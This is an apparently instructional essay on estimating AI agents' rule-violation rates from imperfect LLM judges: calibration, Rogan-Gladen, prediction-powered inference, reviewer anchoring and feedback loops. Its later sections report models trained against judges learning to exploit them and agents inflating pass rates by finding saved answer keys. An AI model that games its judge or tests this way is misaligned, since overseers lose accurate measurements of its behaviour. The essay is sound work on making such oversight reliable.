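Sometimes checking the agreed labels shows that almost all of them are correct. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished talking, records two sources for each label. A listener checked 197 clips and found 99.3% of the labels correct where the sources agreed and 93.5% where they did not. Weighting each group by its share of the test set gives an overall label accuracy of 97.1%. Assuming that every agreed label was correct would have given 97.5%, a negligible difference for a model that scores 86%. But the 99.3% probably reflects a single wrong label, so the error rate among agreed cases is uncertain.

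## Correcting the judge's score for known errors

A random sample with expert labels can also correct the judge's results on cases that nobody has labelled. A company may want to know how often its agents break a rule. The judge can check every action cheaply, but its flag rate (8.75% in the invented example) overstates the true rate of 5%. The developer can use the labelled sample, known as a calibration set, to measure the judge's error and adjust the flag rate.

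### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the classic adjustment in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It adds up the two sources of flags, violations that the judge catches and harmless actions that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

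flag rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the estimator:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented judge, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375/0.75, or 5%.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is the rate at which the judge flags violations (80%) minus the rate at which it flags harmless actions (5%). If J is zero, flags carry no information and the formula fails, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out. A calibration set that contains only flagged actions always makes J appear to be zero, because sensitivity appears to be 100% and specificity 0%.

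When violations are rare, the corrected violation rate depends mostly on the judge's specificity. If the developer assumes a specificity of 96% when it is actually 95%, the estimate rises from 5% to 6.25%. A one-point error in sensitivity changes the estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### How many labelled cases it takes

The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, and the interval around the corrected rate should account for the uncertainty in those estimates, but many intervals do not. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly, and several alternatives treat sensitivity and specificity as exactly known.

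Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an interval based on this variance, with small adjustments for limited samples:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here θ is the corrected rate, p is the flag rate among n unlabelled cases, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled positive and negative cases. In simulations with 200 labelled cases, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few values where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

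Suppose an expert labels 500 random actions from the invented example, the judge scores the other 9,500, and the developer wants the violation rate in the agents' continuing traffic. On average, the expert finds 25 violations and the corrected rate is 5%, plus or minus 2.8 points. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity. Scoring millions more actions with the judge would narrow the interval only to plus or minus 2.7 points.

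Lee and colleagues give a favourable example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge accepts 30% of all answers and 30% of incorrect answers, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval is cut off there. If the same judge accepted 50% of all answers, the formula above would require nearly 900 labels.

The division of labels between positive and negative cases also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, perhaps ten of each, and then choosing

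m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

For the invented judge, this rule divides 500 labels into about 420 harmless actions and 80 violations. The resulting interval is plus or minus 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for an even split. But a plain random sample is just as precise here, and the expert would have to read about 1,600 random actions to find 80 violations. The rule is more useful when a team already has labelled cases of both kinds and needs to run an expensive judge on some of them.

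### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. The developer starts with the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled cases and subtracts the amount by which the judge overflagged the labelled ones:

estimate = flag rate on unlabelled cases − (flag rate on labelled cases − human rate on labelled cases)

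In the invented example, this is on average 8.75% − (8.75% − 5%) = 5%.

A tuned version lets the developer decide how much weight λ to give the judge:

estimate = human rate on labelled cases + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled cases − flag rate on labelled cases)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge. Suppose the 500 labelled actions include 22 violations (4.4%) and 35 flags (7.0%), while the judge flags 8.8% of the other actions. The labelled sample has a lower flag rate than the other actions, so it probably has a lower violation rate too, and the estimate should be higher than 4.4%. The best λ for the invented judge is about 0.42, which gives 5.2%. The original method gives 6.2% because it adds the full 1.8-point difference in flag rates, as if every missing flag were a missing violation.

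*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. The original method has no such guarantee. With 500 random labels, the average 95% intervals for the invented example are:

| Method | Interval around 5% |
|---|---|
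| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±1.6 points |

Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. The invented judge is wrong on 5.75% of actions, while only 5% of actions are violations, so its verdicts add more noise than they remove unless the developer gives them less weight. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns about this effect and proposes using only the more reliable predictions. The tuned method is as precise here as about 730 human labels alone, which is a useful gain but far smaller than one might expect from 9,500 judge verdicts.

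A developer who treats the judge's verdicts as correct labels when planning the sample size will collect too few human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed, which reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the judge is uninformative.

### What the 2026 comparisons found

Chen and colleagues proved that, with large random samples, original prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator for any useful but imperfect judge. For yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version has the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve from the same information.

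They also tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They kept 10% of the human choices as labels, which gave 41 to 49 per pair of models. The average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the original one, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. But a standard 90% interval from those labels alone would be only about 24 to 26 points wide, so even the best method apparently gained nothing from these judges, whose sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46 (guessing gives 1).

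The other comparisons with human labels alone concern the Rogan-Gladen correction. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat using the same number of human labels alone. Even then, it does so only when about half of all cases are positive. None of seven judges met the accuracy requirement on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

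In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, eight models judged one another's answers to exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking random answers by hand. GPT-5.5 was usually correct, so a judge that accepted most of its answers would have high accuracy even if it was bad at spotting the wrong ones.

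In the six successful pairings, the saving covered the cost of running the judge only if a human label cost more than a certain amount, which ranged from $0.09 in the best pairing to $21.55 in the worst. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to calibrate the judge.

### When the labelled cases have a different mix

Rogan-Gladen works even when the calibration set has a different share of violations from real traffic, which can outweigh the drawback of its wide intervals. Suppose half the calibration set for the invented judge is violations and half is harmless actions. The judge flags 42.5% of the set, 7.5 points below the true 50%. Prediction-powered inference adds those 7.5 points to the flag rate in real traffic and returns 16.25% instead of the true 5%. Rogan-Gladen still returns 5%, because sensitivity and specificity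 don't depend on the share of violations.

Lee and colleagues found the same in simulation. When they fixed the true rate in the test data at 50% and varied it in the calibration set from 25% to 75%, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. Their result assumes that the judge's error rates for each class are the same in both sets, so unusually blatant violations in the calibration set would bias Rogan-Gladen too.

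If the developer chose the labelled cases with known probabilities, inverse-probability weighting corrects the mix of cases, and either method works. Without the weights, neither method works on the usual log of reviewed flags. The judge flagged every labelled action in that log, but only 46% were violations, so Rogan-Gladen divides by zero and prediction-powered inference returns a violation rate of about −46%.

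*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method for researchers who have no sample with gold-standard labels. The method combines several imperfect measurements of each case, much as Dawid-Skene combines several reviewers' labels.

Calibration also requires cases that were not used to train or tune the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if a model has learned from the same data, its errors on that data look too small and the intervals are too narrow. Suppose the developer tuned the invented judge's prompt on the 500 labelled actions until the judge got all of them right, but the judge became no more accurate on other actions. Both methods would then make no correction and return the raw 8.75%.

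### One calibration for several models

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every agent it checks. Suppose a second agent also breaks the rule in 5% of its actions, but more subtly, so the judge catches only 60% of its violations. The judge flags 7.75% of the second agent's actions in total. Using the 80% sensitivity measured on the first agent, the Rogan-Gladen correction estimates a violation rate of 3.7%, so the second agent looks safer than the first because the judge misses more of its violations.

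Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed how large this error can become. When two models share a calibration, the corrected difference between them is

difference in true rates = difference in judge's rates / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Any difference in how the judge treats the two models goes into the numerator, so a small denominator magnifies it. A 3-point mismatch becomes 4 points when the denominator is 0.75 and 30 points when it is 0.1.

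Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro's biology questions, where Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4.8 points | |
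| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −64 to 53 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | 14.9 | 6 to 24 |

Correcting every model's score with the same estimates of the judge's error rates (a shared calibration) was worse than not correcting at all. The Rogan-Gladen formula treated Gemma's rejected answers as Gemma's mistakes and put its accuracy at 24%, when it was 77%. The formula's denominator, the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was only 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge's verdicts on Gemma's answers were close to guesses. Prediction-powered inference identified the right winner but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. Switching methods would not fix the problems of a shared calibration, since Fiedler also proved that prediction-powered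 inference becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula when models share one.

Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity, specificity and the denominator separately for each model and reporting them with intervals. A clear difference between models is a reason not to share a calibration, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. On mathematics questions, the two models' denominators did not clearly differ and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Checking also requires labels for each model, which removes much of the saving.

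### Bounding the judge's error rates

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the truth. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) keep these estimates within set bounds. Within those bounds, they look for the combination of true rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fits all the labels and verdicts. By default, the bounds are 75% intervals calculated from the labelled cases, so they tighten as labels accumulate.

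On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference. Estimating separately for groups of cases with similar judge confidence brought the reduction to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. These modest gains come with some bias. Shen and colleagues show that if a developer fixes the error rates at wrong values, more data does not remove the bias. A wrong false-alarm rate biases the estimate most when failures are rare. Their theory covers fixed values but not bounds calculated from the same labels, which the default version uses, so the support for that version comes from experiments.

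Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the violation rate is below a limit. For this, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into a flag rate and then lower that flag rate to allow for uncertainty. If the limit is 7%, the invented judge would flag 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.07 = 10.25% of actions at the limit. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, any flag rate below about 9.7% would pass, including the agents' 8.75%. With error rates estimated from 500 random labels, the flag rate has to be below about 8.4%, so the agents fail although their true violation rate is 5%. Feng and colleagues call this loss from estimating the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap". They accept less statistical power than prediction-powered inference offers because their test shows which type of judge error is the obstacle.

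### When the reviewers are wrong too

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the labels come from the blind reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 29.1% and its specificity 94.6%. Rogan-Gladen then gives

(0.0875 + 0.9456 − 1) / (0.2911 + 0.9456 − 1) = 14%

This 14% is the violation rate the reviewers would report if they labelled everything. It includes the effect of their mistakes, because the formula corrects the judge's verdicts to match the reviewers' opinions. Prediction-powered inference also returns 14%.

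If the developer knows the reviewers' error rates, a second correction can account for their mistakes, using the same formula with the reviewers' rates in place of the judge's: (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 5%.

We can also recover the judge's sensitivity. Reviewers called 407.5 of the 875 flagged actions violations. If x of these actions are violations, reviewers should call 0.9x + 0.1(875 − x) of them violations, which equals 407.5 when x is 400. The judge therefore caught 400 of 500 violations, or 80%. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives the general formulas for medical tests.

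The second correction requires knowing the reviewers' error rates very accurately. If their specificity is really 91% and the developer assumes 90%, the corrected rate is 3.8% instead of 5%. Measuring their specificity to within one point takes about 3,500 harmless cases with known labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows mathematically that reviewing more cases cannot remove this uncertainty, and that one label per case is not enough to determine the true rate if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are. The paper does not test this on real reviewers. For most teams, having an expert label a few hundred random cases is probably a better use of time than measuring less reliable reviewers' errors and correcting for them.

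Anchoring makes the second correction unreliable, partly because reviewers' error rates change when they see the judge's verdict. The reviewers who defer to the judge in half of their disagreements label 11.4% of actions as violations. If the developer corrects that figure using the 90% accuracy measured in a blind test, the estimated violation rate is 1.7%.

Measuring the reviewers' accuracy while they can see the judge's verdicts fixes this. They then label 85% of violations and 92.5% of harmless actions correctly, and the correction again gives a violation rate of 5%. But the estimate of the judge's sensitivity is still wrong, because calculating it requires the reviewers' mistakes to be independent of the judge's. Anchored reviewers call 641 of the flagged actions violations, partly because the judge flagged them. The equation treats these labels as independent evidence that the flags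 are correct, so it estimates that the judge caught 743 violations when there are only 500.

Milder anchoring is harder to notice because it doesn't produce an impossible result. If reviewers defer to the judge in only one of every 20 disagreements and the developer still assumes that reviewers are 90% accurate, the estimated violation rate is 4.7% and the judge's estimated sensitivity is 92%. Both estimates are plausible, but the sensitivity is 12 percentage points too high.

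Medical researchers have met the same problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% because it tends to miss the same patients as the reference test. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several corrections on simulated tests with shared errors. None had been designed for shared errors, and all performed poorly. A developer can avoid the problem by calibrating only on cases that reviewers labelled without seeing the judge's verdict, although the judge and reviewers may still find the same cases hard.

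### What each method assumes

Reviewer decisions most often violate the assumption about selection, because people mainly review what the judge flagged. A random audit with recorded sampling probabilities fixes this problem. It is harder to correct labels that depend on the judge's verdict, because no formula can remove that dependence without labels from someone who didn't see the verdict. The first four methods in the table also assume that the labels are correct.

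| Method | Selection of labelled cases | Independence | Stability | Assumption reviewer decisions most often break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Random within each class, though the mix may differ | Judge has not learned from these cases | Same sensitivity and specificity in labelled and unlabelled cases | Selection |
| Prediction-powered inference | Random from the same traffic, or with known probabilities | Judge has not learned from these cases | Same average gap between verdicts and labels | Selection |
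| One calibration for several models | As for Rogan-Gladen | Judge has not learned from these cases | Same sensitivity and specificity for every model | Stability |
| Bounded error rates | Random from the same traffic | Judge has not learned from these cases | True error rates lie within the bounds | Selection |
| Second correction for reviewer error | As for the first correction | Reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's | Reviewers are as accurate as when the developer tested them | Independence |

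## How feedback loops distort the test set and the judge

The corrections described so far assume that the judge, the reviewers and the agents stay the same while the developer measures them. In practice, developers use reviewer decisions to change the judge, the judge's verdicts affect what reviewers see and think, and other developers use those verdicts to train the agents. A feedback loop occurs when the judge's past verdicts shape the cases, labels or behaviour later used to measure it. Four such loops can raise a judge's score without improving the judge, and a company can have all four at once.

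### Testing the judge on corrections it has learned from

LangChain's tool LangSmith has a feature that makes this loop easy to create. Chase (2024), in *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences*, announced it as "self-improving" evaluation. It works like this:

1. The judge scores an output.
2. A reviewer corrects the score and can add an explanation.
3. LangSmith stores the correction as a worked example.
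4. The next time the judge runs, LangSmith puts stored examples into its prompt.

According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, the evaluator's prompt includes five examples by default, and the software picks them at random if more than five are available.

Human corrections are a sensible way to teach a judge, but testing the judge on the same corrections starts a feedback loop. LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Corrections* describes corrections as the ground truth for both measuring and improving a judge. LangChain's *Improve LLM-as-judge evaluators using human feedback* explains a related feature that compares the judge with an expert on a set of labelled examples, starting with at least 20. The developer reads the disagreements, rewrites the prompt and runs the judge on the same examples again. The guide warns against overfitting,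 which means fitting quirks of particular examples instead of learning something general, and advises adding more examples and testing on them.

Suppose a judge is right on 15 of 20 labelled cases and the developer puts the other five into its prompt as examples. The judge can copy those five answers and score 100%, even if it is still right on only 75% of new cases. In a test set of 500 cases, copying five answers would add at most one percentage point, so copying matters mainly when the set is small.

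Picking the prompt that scores best on the test set inflates the reported score, even if no test case appears in any of the prompts. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts that are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, then reports the highest score. By luck alone, that score will average about 93% on a test set of 20 cases and about 83% on one of 500.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, give a real example. They needed a judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a sentence expressed facts from a database. They labelled 540 cases and repeatedly revised the prompt to bring one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, closer to their labels. Then they gave the final prompt to several models and tested them on 108 further cases that had played no part in the tuning. The table shows weighted kappa, a version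 of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

| Judge | 540 tuning cases | 108 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview (used for tuning) | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The other judges did about as well on the held-out cases as before, so those cases were evidently not much harder in general. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which seems right, although 108 cases are too few to say how large it was. They chose Kimi K3 as their main judge because it was much cheaper than Claude Opus 5. Using DeepSeek's scores instead would have made their study's main effect look three to four times larger.

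### How quickly a test set wears out

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes repeated testing as a closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set. If a developer fixes k versions of a judge in advance and tests them on n cases, the largest error among the k scores grows roughly in proportion to √(log k / n). If the developer designs each version after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 10 versions to 100 multiplies the first expression by about 1.4 and the second by about 3.2. Once there are as many versions as cases, the second expression no longer gives a useful limit on the error.

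That is a worst case, and experience with large benchmarks has been much better. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections used in thousands of papers. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old set also did better on the new one, so there was little or no sign of overfitting. The paper attributes this to similarity among the models. When models make mostly the same mistakes, trying many of them is less likely to turn up one that scores well only by luck. Different prompts for one judge probably lead to similar mistakes too, so a developer should expect a smaller jump than the one from 80% to 93% in the example. But this result may not fully carry over to judges, because a judge's test set may contain only 20 cases, while the original image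 test sets contain at least 10,000 images each.

Automated prompt writing makes the problem worse because a program can try far more versions than a person. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to human ratings. An early prototype replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the placeholder.

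Wrong labels can do similar damage. The same report describes a model that checked contract clauses against compliance rules, with human reviewers' decisions as labels. The software that loaded the labels had reversed some of them, and the optimiser deleted correct rules to fit the reversed labels. A held-out set would not have revealed this if its labels had gone through the same software.

To break the loop, the developer can assign each case on arrival to either improving the judge or testing it. Near-duplicates, such as two actions from one session, should have the same assignment. Even then, each time the developer changes the judge in response to a test score, the test set becomes a less reliable measure of how the judge will do on new cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that the only known safe approach had been to collect a fresh set each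 time, and offers a way to reuse one set for longer. The method limits how much each answer reveals about the held-out cases, partly by adding random noise to the answer. Most teams will find it simpler to check the final test set rarely and replace it after a few uses.

### When the judge chooses the next test cases

If reviewers see only what the judge flags, even one round hides the violations it misses, and repeated rounds can remove whole kinds of violation from the test set. Researchers described this loop in predictive policing, where software uses crime records to decide where officers go. Officers mostly discover crime where the software sends them, and their discoveries become the records it uses next.

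*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. Each day the software draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. A fair division, in proportion to these rates, would send the officer to B about 52% of the time. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of visits instead approaches 100%. If the crime rates are equal, the final division depends on the starting records and luck.

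They also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. For the two districts with the most recorded incidents, estimated drug use justified splitting officers about 57% to 43%, but the simulation ended up sending every officer to one district. Adding reports from residents, which do not depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not remove it. Inverse-probability weighting, the method already used for audits, did remove it by counting a discovered crime for less when the software had been more likely to send an officer there. The simplified model assumes that visits reveal the true crime rate, so real policing could go wrong in other ways too.

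A judge's flags direct reviewers in much the same way. In the invented example, suppose that 100 of the 500 violations are indirect, for instance because the agent runs a harmless-looking script that deletes files. The judge catches only 10% of these, but 97.5% of the 400 direct violations, which gives the familiar 400 catches. If reviewers label the flagged actions correctly, the harvested test set contains 390 direct violations and 10 indirect ones. The developer then uses it to choose between two new judges:

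| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violations caught | 99% | 90% |
| Indirect violations caught | 0% | 60% |
| Sensitivity on the harvested set | 97% | 89% |
| True sensitivity | 79% | 84% |

The old judge scores 100% on the harvested set because it chose the cases, so the developer can only compare the new judges with each other. Judge A scores about seven points higher than B on this set, but is actually about five points worse than B and slightly worse than the old judge.

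Once the company adopts A, the next batch collected from similar traffic contains 396 direct violations and no indirect ones. If that batch replaces the old set, the developer can no longer distinguish a judge that catches every indirect violation from one that catches none. If the developer adds it to the old set, the 10 indirect cases fall from 2.5% of the positives to 1.3%, although the true share of indirect violations is 20%.

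These figures assume that A and B catch each kind of violation at the same rate whether or not the old judge caught it, so B catches 60% of indirect violations in both groups. The 10 harvested cases were probably the easiest of the 100, but even if B caught all 10, its score on the harvested set would rise only to 90%, and A would still score higher.

Random audits break this loop, but it takes several of them. Auditing 4% of the actions the old judge passed, and counting each violation found 25 times, estimates both new judges' sensitivity correctly on average. But a single audit finds only about four violations, and more than a third of such audits would still put A ahead. Pooling six audits from similar batches of traffic would reduce that to about 3%. A developer therefore needs to keep the audited cases and their weights instead of starting again with each new judge.

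### When reviewers learn the judge's standards

Anchoring affects reviewers who can see the judge's verdict on a case. Repeated exposure to a judge can also change how people rule before they see its next verdict. The clearest evidence of this comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants.

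In the main experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces. Each group appeared for half a second, and participants said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on those answers. On new groups of faces, the model answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

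Next, new participants judged 150 groups without help and then 300 with the model. On these 300 they gave their own answer first, saw the model's answer and could change theirs. The figures below count only the first answers:

| | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|
| Before working with the model | 49.9% |
| First block with the model | 50.7% |
| Last block with the model | 61.4% |
| Average over all blocks with the model | 56.3% |

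Another group saw answers from people instead of the model. Their own share of "more sad" answers hardly changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%, a difference that chance could explain. This was partly because the human answers were less biased, and partly because people give more weight to an AI's answers. The share in the last block was 55% both when Glickman and Sharot told participants that the model's answers came from a person and when they presented human answers as coming from an AI.

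Glickman and Sharot attributed the jump from 53% to 65% to noise in the labels. When they trained the model on correct labels with 3% switched towards "more sad", it kept a bias of three points. It answered "more sad" every time when they trained it on random labels with the same slight lean. If the faces give the model little to learn from, its best guess is always the more common label. A developer who trains a judge on careless approvals could likewise end up with one that approves even more often than the reviewers did.

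Glickman and Sharot tested one pass, from people to a model to new people. They did not train a second model on the new group's answers, so the claim that the bias would keep growing is an inference. Judging a face shown for half a second is also much more ambiguous than many safety decisions, and the participants had no written criteria. An expert with clear rules may drift less or not at all. Still, people in a related experiment underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them, so a developer can't find out whether reviewers have drifted just by asking them.

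The effect on a judge's score can be large. Suppose reviewers of the 10,000 invented actions see the judge's verdict on an action only after labelling it, and at first make no mistakes. After months of this, they come to regard 45 of the 90 indirect violations that the judge missed as normal behaviour. The test set now contains 455 positives instead of 500, so the judge's measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 88%.

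Reviewers can drift toward the judge's standards even if they record each label before seeing the verdict, because they learn those standards from every verdict they see. A separate group of reviewers who never see the verdicts can help detect this drift. If both groups label the same random cases, and only the usual reviewers agree with the judge more often each month, the usual reviewers are probably drifting. Regrading old cases can detect the same change, but it cannot show on its own whether the judge caused it or the reviewers learned something.

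Reviewers who move closer to a good judge may well be learning from it. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots travelled to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their own estimates were off by 13.5 points on average, compared with 15.0 before. Only labels from outside the loop can show whether reviewers have improved.

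### When developers train models on the judge's verdicts

Companies also use judges to train the models being judged, or to choose between versions of them. During training, the judge scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, including wrong ones that the judge mistakenly accepts. After enough training, the judge is checking different outputs from the ones on which the developer measured its accuracy, even if the judge itself hasn't changed.

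In the invented example, suppose the company revises its agent until the judge flags it much less often. In the next 10,000 actions, direct violations fall from 400 to 100, but indirect ones rise from 100 to 200. The judge catches about 98 of the direct ones and 20 of the indirect ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 500 | 300 |
| Violations the judge catches | 400 | about 118 |
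| True sensitivity | 80% | 39% |
| Sensitivity on a correctly labelled set of the old agent's actions | 80% | 80% |

The agent has improved, since it commits 40% fewer violations. But the judge catches 71% fewer violations than before. It now misses most of the remaining violations, and the old test set does not show this.

Wang measured a shift like this in real models. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded them for solutions that a fixed judge considered correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. For a model with half a billion parameters and a judge with three billion, the results were:

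| | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| New answers that the judge accepted | 57% | 91% |
| New answers that were correct | 33% | 25% |
| Wrong answers that scored above a fixed cut-off | 27% | 86% |

At that cut-off, the share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from about 73% to 14%, although the judge itself had not changed. The share caught by a larger judge from the same family fell less, from 84% to 53%.

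Wang also trained models on the correct labels as a control. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 percentage points with correct labels, so the judge had kept that model from improving. The half-billion-parameter model did not measurably improve even with correct labels, so the judge does not explain why it failed to learn. The judge probably does explain part of the decline, since that model ended at 32% with correct labels. The study covered small models and one kind of problem, with two to four runs for each pairing, and larger models may behave differently.

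A judge that scores well on a fixed test may still be exploited when a model is trained against it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges that were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on a model's ordinary answers. In training runs on hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. Lyu and colleagues define exposure as how often the model produces a certain kind of bad answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Exposure predicted exploitation better than accuracy did. In all 12 main runs where a model exploited the judge, the first weakness it exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

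Their data also show why a test set drawn from past outputs misses the problem. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 answers were of the kinds that later fooled the judges, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. Because such answers were so rare, Lyu and colleagues had to teach them to the models first. Without this step, no model exploited a judge within 300 training steps. The study is therefore good evidence about which weaknesses a model will find, but not about how often models find them unaided.

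A second judge is not always a sufficient check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger reference judge, then used the small judges to train other models. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the models' scores from those judges rose to the maximum, while their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. The fixed test did not reveal this problem, because a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning agreed with the reference slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first.

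Models trained with the reasoning judges also scored well with the reference judge. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one such model, they found that the answers misled the judges instead of doing what users had asked. The same model scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark that uses a third judge, GPT-4.1, so all three judges had the same weakness.

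The loop can arise without training, when a developer tries many versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores best. In one of Wahi's cases, agents had a measured pass rate of 100% because they had found saved answer keys, but their true rate was 68%. To break the loop, people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts have to label a random sample of the current model's outputs after each round of training or selection.

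### When corrections do improve a judge

The case for these loops is that each correction gives developers information about what experts want, and a better judge finds more violations, which make the next test set broader. LangChain calls this a "data flywheel". In the invented example, if the company had adopted judge B instead of A, the next harvest would have contained 60 indirect violations and 360 direct ones. On that set, a new candidate with A's catch rates would score about 85% and one with B's about 86%, so the better candidate would win narrowly. But the original harvest favours A, so a company that relies on it would choose A and never collect the better set.

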